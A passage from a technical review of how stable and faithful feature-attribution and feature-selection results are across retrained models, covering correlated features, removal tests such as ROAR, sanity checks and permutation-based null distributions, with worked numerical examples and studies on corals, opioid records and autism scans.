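The differences between the sources were smaller on two image datasets. The reason is unclear because the architecture changed along with the data: the team used small fully connected networks for the tables and a convolutional network for the images. They suggest that chance agreement may be more likely for photographs, where the top 10% contains about 307 values instead of a handful. But two random sets that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are, so chance agreement can't explain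 a difference in average overlap.

Models with similar accuracy also made different predictions. For the photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the standard deviation of accuracy within each pool was at most half a percentage point, but for up to half of the test images, at least two of the near-best models predicted different classes.

Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages maps over models also report the spread of the scores, or how often each feature appears in the top k. They also advise recording the seed for each source of randomness separately. Fixing the seeds makes a result reproducible but does not make the set stable, because another seed might give a different set.

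### Thirteen coral samples

Victor is an extreme case, with 13 coral samples and 90,579 features. The features measured genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes, and the task was to identify which samples came from heated water. The study used vertical federated learning, in which laboratories with different measurements of the same samples train a joint model without sharing their raw data.

Each laboratory's part of the network condensed its measurements into 64 numbers. After 20 training steps, the procedure scored every feature by the size of the gradients of those 64 numbers, kept 1,300 features in total, and trained for 30 more steps. Victor then compared the sets using the Nogueira index, which is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical sets:

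| What changed | Gradient saliency | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| The seed, with the same training samples | 0.00–0.06 | 1.00 |
| One of the 12 training samples, with the same seed | 0.13–0.30 | 0.52–0.73 |

Across seeds, the saliency sets were essentially no more alike than random sets. The t-test, which ranks features by the difference between heated and unheated samples, scored 1.00 only because it uses no random numbers. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the t-test was clearly more stable there too. The saliency sets agreed better when the networks shared their starting weights than when they shared their training samples, which suggests that the starting weights largely determined the selection.

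Victor attributes this to the short training before scoring. After 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, the network's weights had changed little from their random initial values. The result is strong evidence against scoring a barely trained network, but weaker evidence against saliency maps in general. The scores also measured each feature's influence on the 64 numbers, not on the final prediction, so a feature could score highly even if its effect on those numbers did not change the prediction.

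The models predicted well even though the selected features were unstable. Models using saliency-selected features had an average AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random heated sample above a random unheated one) of 0.927. Random subsets of the same size reached 0.936, and the model with all features reached 0.869. With only 13 samples, these differences are too uncertain to favour any method. Many of the measurements probably respond to heat, so almost any 1,300 of them are enough to identify heated samples.

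Earlier versions of the paper reported that the saliency procedure stabilised training and that the ordinary model performed no better than chance. In those versions, the software chose which training step to evaluate by computing an AUROC on a single sample. An AUROC needs samples from both classes, so the software returned 0.5 every time and kept its first result. As a result, it evaluated the ordinary model after one step and the saliency model after 21. When both trained for 50 steps, the ordinary model scored 0.842 and the saliency model 0.807 in the same kind of test. Victor withdrew the earlier claims and states that the selected features cannot be interpreted as biomarkers.

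### Changing the training data

A procedure with no randomness can still give a different set when the training data change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows this with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. When every tree used all the data, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings. When the seed stayed fixed and each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 of the 435 feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of model comparisons. A study of such a model should resample the data, since changing the seed has no effect.

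Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, compared several methods on the health records of 11.8 million patients who had received an opioid prescription. The task was to predict opioid use disorder from diagnosis codes, of which there were 1,908. The team repeatedly drew new training sets from the data and measured the average Jaccard index of the selected codes:

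| Method | Top 100 codes | Top 300 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at a fixed starting point | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Difference in frequency between patient groups | 0.950 | 0.898 |
| SHAP on a tree-based model | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Elastic net (a linear model with penalised weights) | 0.689 | 0.684 |

These figures include chance agreement, but with 1,908 codes, correcting for it changes them only slightly. The corrected figure for SHAP is about 0.86 for both set sizes, so the apparent improvement from 100 to 300 codes disappears. Even with millions of patients, the SHAP sets differed noticeably between resamples.

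The first method appears to contradict the coral case, because it also uses gradients from the start of training. But here the starting point is fixed. The model initially gives every patient the same probability p₀, equal to the overall rate of the disorder, and the score of code d is

S_d = Σ |p₀ − y| × log(1 + n_d)

where the sum runs over all medical encounters, y is 1 for patients with the disorder and 0 for the others, and n_d is the number of encounters in which the patient received code d. Only 1.16% of patients have the disorder, so each of them gets about 85 times the weight of a patient without it. As there are also about 85 times as many patients without it, the two groups contribute roughly equal weight.

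The absolute value keeps the contributions from cancelling, so the score is roughly the sum of the code's average recurrence in each group. It therefore mainly measures how common a code is, and a code that is equally common in both groups can rank near the top. With millions of patients, such a ranking is almost perfectly stable. In the study's main model, the top 500 codes predicted better than the 500 selected by any other method, but their stability is not evidence that they are specific to opioid use disorder.

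### Does better prediction mean a more stable set?

If a model has learned almost nothing, its highest scores mostly reflect noise, so models that predict poorly should tend to select unstable sets. Guassi Moreira, Allgaier and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation for their results in *Connectome-Based Predictive Modeling of Concurrent and Prospective Substance Use in Adolescence*. They used brain scans of 5,955 children to predict impulsivity and several measures related to substance use. For measures taken around the time of the scan, the correlation between predicted and actual values was at most about 0.1, and the selected features were scattered across the brain. For measures taken two years later, some correlations were between 0.30 and 0.54, and the features were more concentrated in a few brain networks.

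Scattered features are only indirect evidence of instability, since a real effect could also be spread across the brain. The team selected the top 1,000 features in each of two matched halves of the sample, and the overlap between those lists would be a more direct test. The paper also names different networks for the concentrated pattern in its results and discussion.

Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of the true effects in simulated data and found that the sets from different seeds agreed least when the effects were weak (*Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*). But accurate predictions do not guarantee a stable set, as the coral case shows.

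### Features that can replace each other

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. One training run produces the model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, and another produces 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Their predictions have a correlation of about 0.99, so a test set may not distinguish them, but the gradient ranks x₁ first in one model and x₂ first in the other. Both maps are correct, because each model relies mainly on a different feature.

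How a model divides credit among correlated features depends partly on how it learns. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a highly correlated group and drop the rest. Methods that build trees in sequence also favour one feature, because the first tree to use it removes much of the error that its substitutes could have corrected. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case, the first feature used receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of a substitute with correlation ρ. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but in their experiments it was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Random forests build their trees independently, so the credit evens out as the number of trees grows.

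The order of two correlated features is unstable only when they also have similar importance. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measures of the size of cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48% of model comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important.

The 48% figure mixes two effects, because each new seed also came with a new split into training and test data. When both varied, 162 of the 435 pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seed, the number fell to 102. Retraining alone therefore explains much but not all of the instability.

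### Why no ranking can have every desirable property

Caraker and colleagues prove that the problem has no perfect solution. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature A a higher score than feature B, the ranking puts A above B.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

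The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order of two features, so that one model scores A above B and another scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one model's scores, so it is not faithful to that model. The team also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

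For selected sets, the problem arises only when the cut falls between the two features. Suppose two training runs give these scores:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The top-one and top-three sets are the same in both runs, but the top-two set changes from {A, B} to {A, C}, so no single pair matches both models. The possible solutions are to keep both B and C, drop both, or report the set as "A, and either B or C". All three give up completeness because they don't choose between B and C.

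If B and C are equally likely to come first, two runs share 75% of their top two features on average. In a top-20 set with one such pair at the cutoff, the average overlap would be 97.5%. A single interchangeable pair therefore matters most in short lists, but a long list may have many interchangeable features near its cutoff.

The proof rules out only perfect stability, and it doesn't apply when one feature always outranks the other. How much the conflict matters also depends on the purpose. A bank that must explain a decision needs a faithful explanation of the model it uses, even if retraining would have changed the reason. In a simulation with correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues found that the main reason for refusing a loan depended on which of 25 models was used for 43% of refused applicants. A list that changes with the seed is a more serious problem in a biomarker study,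 because the study makes a claim about a disease.

### How vote splitting hides an important group

Interchangeable features can also disappear when researchers count selections across models. Suppose every model relies heavily on one of three near-identical genes, and chance determines which one. If each model contributes its top two features, the selection frequencies might be:

| Feature | Selection frequency |
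|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 33% |
| Gene 2 | 33% |
| Gene 3 | 33% |
| Gene 4 | 60% |
| Gene 5 | 40% |

With a threshold of 50%, the consensus set contains only gene 4. Every model selected one of the first three genes, so their frequency as a group is 100%, but none of the three meets the threshold individually. The set therefore omits the only source of information that all the models used.

The larger the group of interchangeable genes, the less often each one is selected. If only one of ten such genes enters the set each time the model is retrained, each would be selected in only 10% of runs. Measuring the same biological process in more ways can therefore make it less likely to appear in the results. A threshold low enough to include these genes would also admit many features selected by chance.

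A group of correlated genes can be left out even if every model gives the same set. Suppose the three genes share a total score of 0.30 equally, and two other genes score 0.20 and 0.15. Each member of the group scores 0.10, so the top two are always the other genes. The set is perfectly stable, but it excludes the group with the highest combined score. A stability index that allows for correlated features can't detect the omission, because no selected set contains any member of the group.

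### Remedies and their costs

**Averaging over models** reduces the influence of any single training run. In artificial data with correlated features, Caraker and colleagues averaged absolute SHAP scores over 25 models. Correlated features changed order in 3–4% of comparisons between these averages, compared with 16–19% between single models. To put two features in the right order with 95% probability, the average needs about

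M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models. For two equally important features, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so the sensible result is a tie.

The order of the same pair changed 45% of the time with single models and with averages over ten models, and 30% of the time with averages over 25. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the whole pool contained only 50, so the averages being compared may have used the same models. An average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the model that a hospital or bank uses.

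**Averaging over epochs**, or passes through the training data, takes less compute because it needs only one training run. Gyawali and colleagues averaged the scores from every epoch and compared the results across five seeds. Agreement between seeds rose considerably for images of handwritten digits, but only a little for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

Early epochs can also add the scores of poor models to the average. The team tested this with a selection method designed to keep the expected share of false selections below 20%. The table shows how many features it selected in three medical datasets:

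| Scores used | Proteins in Alzheimer's disease | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Average over all models and epochs | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Average over the 100 models with the lowest error | 60 | 16 | 7 |

Averaging all models selected fewer features than the best single model in two of the three datasets, while averaging only good models selected more in all three. Gyawali and colleagues interpret the larger numbers as greater power to find relevant features, but nobody knows which features are relevant in these datasets. In their simulations, where the relevant features were known, the best single model found 53% of them and the two averages over good models found 56% and 60%.

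**Grouping features** avoids vote splitting by scoring interchangeable features together. In the gene example, the three genes would appear as one group with a frequency of 100%. The result would no longer identify a single gene, but the separate frequencies did not do that reliably either. Researchers must also choose how strongly features need to correlate to form a group, and should do so before they see the selected features.

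*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages an image's gradients within patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which made the maps of separately trained networks more alike. It also proves that this averaging cannot move a map further from the one an ideally trained model would give, if the ideal model's map is averaged in the same way.

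However, the proof holds for any division of the image, including an arbitrary one. Treating the whole image as a single patch would remove all differences between locations, so greater agreement does not show that the patches are meaningful. Positive and negative gradients within a patch can also cancel.

Smoothing averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) shows mathematically and in experiments that this makes maps more stable when the training data or the randomness of training changes. Adding more noise increases stability but moves the map further from the model's original gradients. That may be acceptable for studying general patterns, but less so for finding a fault in a particular model.

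Smoothing does not solve the problem of interchangeable features. The models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ each have a constant gradient, so averaging it over noisy copies of the input changes nothing. The top-ranked feature is still x₁ in the first model and x₂ in the second.

### The same test inside language models

Researchers also use retraining to test features learned inside language models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many components, on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 and changed only the seed. Each learned 16,384 features, and a feature counted as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The result depends on this threshold. On average, a feature reappeared in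 about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features had much less effect on the model's predictions than removing stable ones. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same part of the layer's activity each time. This resembles the problem with correlated inputs, where each model captures the same information but divides it among different features. In small synthetic tests, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, found that 55% of the known features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered" across three seeds.

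## Does the model depend on the selected features?

A procedure can select the same features in every retrained model even if none of those models depends on them. To test for dependence, researchers remove features from the input and record how the output changes.

### Removing the set or keeping only the set

For an input x and a selected set S, let x∖S be the input without the features in S, and let x_S be the input with only those features left. "Removing" a feature usually means replacing its value with something neutral, such as zero or an average. The two basic tests are then

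comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖S)

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x_S)

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, introduced both measures. High comprehensiveness means that the output falls a lot without the set. A small sufficiency gap means that the output falls only a little when the model receives only the set. *ERASER* calls this gap "sufficiency", so lower values are better, but Gu and colleagues use the same word for f(x_S), so higher values are better.

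A hypothetical model has four input features, A, B, C and D. Its output starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if A, B or both are visible, and rises by 0.2 if C is visible. D has no effect. The complete input gives 0.9.

| Set | Output without the set | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the set | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
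| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Feature A restores most of the output on its own, but removing it changes nothing because B is still there. It therefore scores well on sufficiency but no better than the irrelevant feature D on comprehensiveness. A study that removed redundant genes one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. Features that work only in combination have the opposite problem. If the output rose only when A and B were both visible, removing A would have the full effect, but A alone would restore nothing.

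The best pair also depends on the test. A and B have the highest comprehensiveness, while A and C have the smallest sufficiency gap. Neither pair is wrong, so a study should report both tests.

The gap is easier to interpret next to the output for an empty input. If a model gives 0.8 for an empty input and 0.9 for the complete one, even an irrelevant set has a gap of only 0.1. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) therefore uses a normalised version. When the output for the set lies between those two values, this version equals

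[f(x_S) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)]

For A in the example, this is 0.6/0.8, so A alone restores 75% of what the features contribute.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The results of both tests depend on the size of the set, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that a good size can be hard to choose. One remedy is to repeat the tests at several sizes and average the results. Deletion and insertion curves do this for a complete ranking. The deletion curve starts with the whole input and removes features from the highest-ranked to the lowest, so if the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

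Here are the curves for two rankings in the example, with the area measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |

The first ranking scores better on deletion because it removes both redundant features early, while the second scores better on insertion because it adds new information sooner. Many studies, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness. This gives 0.25 for the first ranking and 0.20 for the second, which hides the fact that deletion and insertion disagree about which ranking is better.

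Whether a higher or lower score is better can also vary. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. With this measure, a larger deletion area is better, because removing tokens in the order of a good ranking changes the prediction early.

These scores are weak evidence for a feature set that someone chose by maximising them. The search by Gu and colleagues picks the mask that produces the strongest response from the model, which is what the sufficiency test measures. A high sufficiency score for that mask therefore shows that the search worked. Measuring comprehensiveness or using a different replacement value would be a more independent check. Sarpong and Commey describe a more extreme case, where the test is completeness and methods such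 as integrated gradients pass automatically.

### What replaces a removed feature

The main objection to all these tests, as to occlusion, is that the output may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, even if the removed features were unimportant.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which reduced the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

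A replacement value can also carry information. Fluid and missing tissue appear dark on many brain scans, so blacking out the hippocampus might look like extreme shrinkage. A network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease could then become more confident in the diagnosis, making comprehensiveness negative even though the network relies on that region.

One option is to fill the gap with something more plausible, such as a blurred version of the image or an estimate based on the surrounding pixels. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) goes further and generates a new version of the video without the content being tested.

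*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several replacements and found that those that removed information most effectively also pushed images out of the training distribution fastest, while those that kept images more natural left more information behind. A small drop after a more natural replacement could therefore mean either that the feature is unimportant or that the model can still infer it. The paper also found that insertion scores depend less on the replacement value than deletion scores do. The reason is a flaw in the insertion test, which starts from an unnatural image and so gives high scores to rankings that quickly make the image look normal again.

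Some researchers average the results over several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, uses black, the mean colour and a blurred image. Averaging reduces the influence of any one choice, but the separate results are more informative. If a set passes with black but fails with blur, it may have passed because of the black patches.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different reply, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

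1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other percentages of removed pixels.

The new network is trained on altered images, so the replacement colour is no longer unfamiliar to it. A larger loss of accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution method. The team tested 18 methods on three image datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that ignores negative signals) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two kinds of method clearly did better. Both combine the maps of many noisy copies of the image, one by averaging the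 squared scores and the other by taking their variance.

Retraining in step 3 produces a different model, which is a problem for ROAR. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.98, the label is the sign of the first, and a model uses only the first. Setting that feature to zero would reduce the model's accuracy to chance (50%). A retrained model would use the second feature and reach about 94%, assuming normally distributed features. ROAR would therefore rate the first feature as almost unimportant, although the original model depends on it completely.

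Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original one and that redundancy can hide a feature's importance. They address redundancy by removing increasing percentages of the features, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last of the interchangeable features is gone. This can reveal a redundant group, but not which of its members the original model used.

The paper that introduced ROAR compares removing features with and without retraining on a dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When the other 12 were removed first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to go. The paper concludes that the test without retraining was misleading. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative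 features to subtract that noise from the other four. The fixed model therefore did depend on the 12 features, as the test without retraining indicated, even though retraining correctly showed that the information about the label was in the other four.

A large drop in accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the model depends on the removed features either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case with two independent coin flips, where the label equals the first. Suppose one model uses the first flip, and another, badly trained, uses the second. A correct map for the second model selects the second flip, and retraining without that flip still gives perfect accuracy. A map that always selects the first flip contains no information about either model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing that flip reduces the retrained accuracy to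 50% every time.

The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a Gaussian filter. This blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add any information about it, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later benchmark that estimates the missing pixels instead of retraining. This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form compact areas, while a new network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

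Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map selects exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a hole with the bird's outline, and the network may recognise the species from that outline. Accuracy would then stay high, and a good map would appear poor.

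### Choosing a method for autism scans

*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later applied ROAR to biomarker research, using it to choose among seven attribution methods. The data came from 884 people at 17 sites, 408 of them autistic. For each person, the team calculated the correlation in activity between every pair of 116 brain regions, giving 6,670 connections. A separate selection method picked 1,000 of these as the input to a small neural network, which distinguished autistic from non-autistic people with 98.2% accuracy.

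The team ranked the 1,000 connections with each attribution method, set the top-ranked ones to zero and retrained the network. They did this at 13 levels, from 1% to 99% of the connections. Accuracy dropped most steeply with integrated gradients, and three related methods (DeepLift, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap) gave similar results. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), notes that the difference was already visible after removing the top 1% (ten connections). LIME did little better than random removal. The study plots the drops but doesn't give their sizes in the text.

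On this basis, the team chose integrated gradients and counted how often each brain region appeared among the top connections. In data from three preprocessing pipelines, areas involved in vision appeared most often, particularly the calcarine sulcus.

Within this dataset, the comparison is good evidence that integrated gradients found connections with more information about the diagnosis than LIME did. It is weaker evidence that integrated gradients is better than the three methods with similar curves, because retrained networks vary and the article does not report this variation for the ROAR results. The comparison also does not show that the original network depended on the visual areas, because every accuracy after removal comes from a new network. A more direct test would set the same connections to zero in the original network and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from setting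 random connections to zero.

Vidya and colleagues suggest that LIME did badly because changing individual connections disrupts patterns across the whole brain. Sampling noise in LIME's 1,000 coefficients could also explain the result. Running LIME repeatedly on one person's data would help distinguish the two explanations. They also say that LIME did well in the original ROAR study, in contrast to their own result, but that study, by Hooker and colleagues, did not test LIME.

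A more basic concern is that the team used the diagnoses to select the initial 1,000 connections. The article does not say whether they repeated this selection within each training fold. If they used everyone's diagnosis, the test participants' diagnoses influenced the choice of inputs, and both the 98.2% accuracy and the ROAR curves could be too optimistic. According to the study, earlier deep learning models that used the connections directly reached at most 66.8% accuracy.

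### Why the comparison needs random sets

LIME's result is meaningful only because the study included random removal. Without it, any fall in accuracy would have looked like evidence that LIME had found important connections. Removing features almost always does some damage, so the useful quantity is the excess over chance:

excess comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of S − average comprehensiveness of random sets of the same size

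In the example with four features, the six possible pairs have an average comprehensiveness of 0.2 and an average sufficiency gap of 0.2. A and B have a comprehensiveness of 0.6, well above average, but their sufficiency gap is no better than that of a random pair. A and C have a sufficiency gap of 0, which is better than average, but their comprehensiveness is exactly 0.2.

The random sets need to be the same size as the selected set because removing more features harms the model's predictions more. Random controls are just as important when testing sufficiency, since many inputs are so redundant that almost any large subset is enough. In Victor's coral study, for instance, random subsets predicted about as well as the selected features.

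Random controls should match the selected set in shape as well as size, for example by moving the same outline to random positions. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy without the scattered pixels but only 28% without the rectangle. Removing a compact region highlighted by a map would therefore lower accuracy much more than removing scattered pixels, even if the region were arbitrary. For brain scans, the controls should also come from inside the brain, because removing empty background has no effect and would make any selected region look important by comparison.

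### Guarantees when more features become visible

Even when a feature set passes the sufficiency test, the prediction can change once the model receives more of the input. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a network correctly classifies a goldfish from the 25% of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but predicts an axolotl when one more patch is included.

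They call a set stable if revealing any further features leaves the predicted class unchanged. This differs from the stability of the selection, because here the set is fixed and the prediction may change. Checking every combination of further features is rarely feasible. With 16 of 64 patches selected, the other 48 have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible combinations.

Xue and colleagues avoid this search by changing the model. Their smoothed model averages the original model's class probabilities over many masked copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature makes a difference only in the copies that keep it, so it can change each averaged probability by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, which narrows the gap between them by at most 2λ. If their probabilities for the selected set are g₁ and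 g₂, the prediction is therefore safe for up to

r = (g₁ − g₂) / (2λ)

additional features. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so revealing any two further patches cannot change the prediction. A similar formula, using the probabilities for the complete input, gives the number of unselected features that one can safely hide.

The guarantee is mathematically certain, but it applies to the smoothed model, so that model must also make the predictions. Each prediction took 64 evaluations of the original network in most of the experiments. A smaller λ allows a larger r but hides more of the input, which lowered accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. Even then, r cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is four patches out of 64 when λ is 1/8. The true limits are probably much higher, because a direct search for patches that would change the prediction often failed until it had revealed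 or hidden up to half of the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace certainty with a probability. Their stability rate is the share of all ways to reveal up to r further features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by trying N random additions on the original model, with no smoothing. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

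N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

When ε and δ are both 0.1, 150 additions are enough, regardless of the number of features. If 141 of them leave the prediction unchanged, the estimated rate is 94%, and the true rate is at least 84% with 90% confidence.

This guarantee covers typical additions, so it can miss a rare one that changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected the top 49, leaving 147. Suppose revealing one particular patch always changes the prediction. For r = 1, the stability rate would still be 99.3%, and 150 random additions would miss that patch about 36% of the time. Trying all 147 patches would take fewer model evaluations and would certainly find it. For larger r, an exhaustive check soon becomes impossible, so sampling is the practical choice.

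In tests on image models, feature sets from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than sets from gradient-based methods, and all had higher rates than random sets. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, a language model. Jin and colleagues note that the results depend on the selection rule and how the test hides features, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

A high stability rate also doesn't mean the set explains the original prediction. The rate compares each result with the prediction from the selected set alone, which may differ from the prediction for the complete input. A study should therefore first check that the two predictions match. If a model gives the same class for every input, any set has a stability rate of 100%, even a random one.

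## Could the selection have arisen by chance?

A selection procedure usually returns some features even when there is nothing to find. To judge a result, researchers need the procedure's null distribution, which shows what it gives in that case. They choose a statistic T, such as a feature's selection frequency or the size of the consensus set, and compute it once for the real analysis and B times for randomised versions. The p-value is then

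p = (1 + number of randomised analyses with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this test for interpretability methods in general. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 randomised analyses and 0.0099 for 100. What a small p-value rules out depends on what the researcher randomises:

| What the researcher randomises | A small p-value means the result would be unusual if |
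|---|---|
| The model's weights | the model had learned nothing |
| The labels, rerunning the whole pipeline | the labels were unrelated to the inputs |
| The values of a feature | that feature carried no information |

### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained image networks before and after replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

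With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Because the scores are calculated partly from the pixel values, a selection rule that ignores signs may pick much the same pixels from a trained network and an untrained one.

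Later work showed that the test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure may partly reflect the choice of data. Passing the test is weak evidence, because a method that computed its scores from the weights by an arbitrary formula would pass too.

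Untrained networks are a useful baseline for a selected set, and a stricter one than random guessing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing at every layer. However, they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activity of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Similarly, a feature's selection frequency could far exceed the binomial baseline and still be typical of untrained networks.

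### Shuffled labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly, although many attributions had changed sign. A map that shows a recognisable object is therefore poor evidence that the network learned anything true about that object.

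To test a selected set this way, researchers must rerun every step that used the labels, including any feature preselection, the tuning, the training and the choice of both thresholds. The autism study by Vidya and colleagues, for example, used the diagnoses to choose 1,000 connections before training. Shuffling the diagnoses only after that step would give the real analysis an advantage over the shuffled ones and make the p-value too small.

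Rerunning the whole pipeline also shows the problem with counting subjects under one model. In the earlier linear example, the same 500 of 10,000 features were selected in every subject. A model trained on shuffled labels would also give 500 features a frequency of 100%, so the p-value for the size of the consensus set would be 1.

A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the inputs, but not why. Shuffling the labels across hospitals breaks any link between diagnosis and hospital, so traces of a hospital's scanner could produce a significant result. Shuffling only within each hospital avoids this. If all the patients came from one hospital and all the healthy people from another, shuffling within hospitals would change nothing, and it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the result came from the disease or the scanner.

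### Random features and knockoffs

Another approach is to add known irrelevant features to the input and count how many the procedure selects. The simplest is a shuffled copy of a real feature, with the same values assigned to the wrong subjects.

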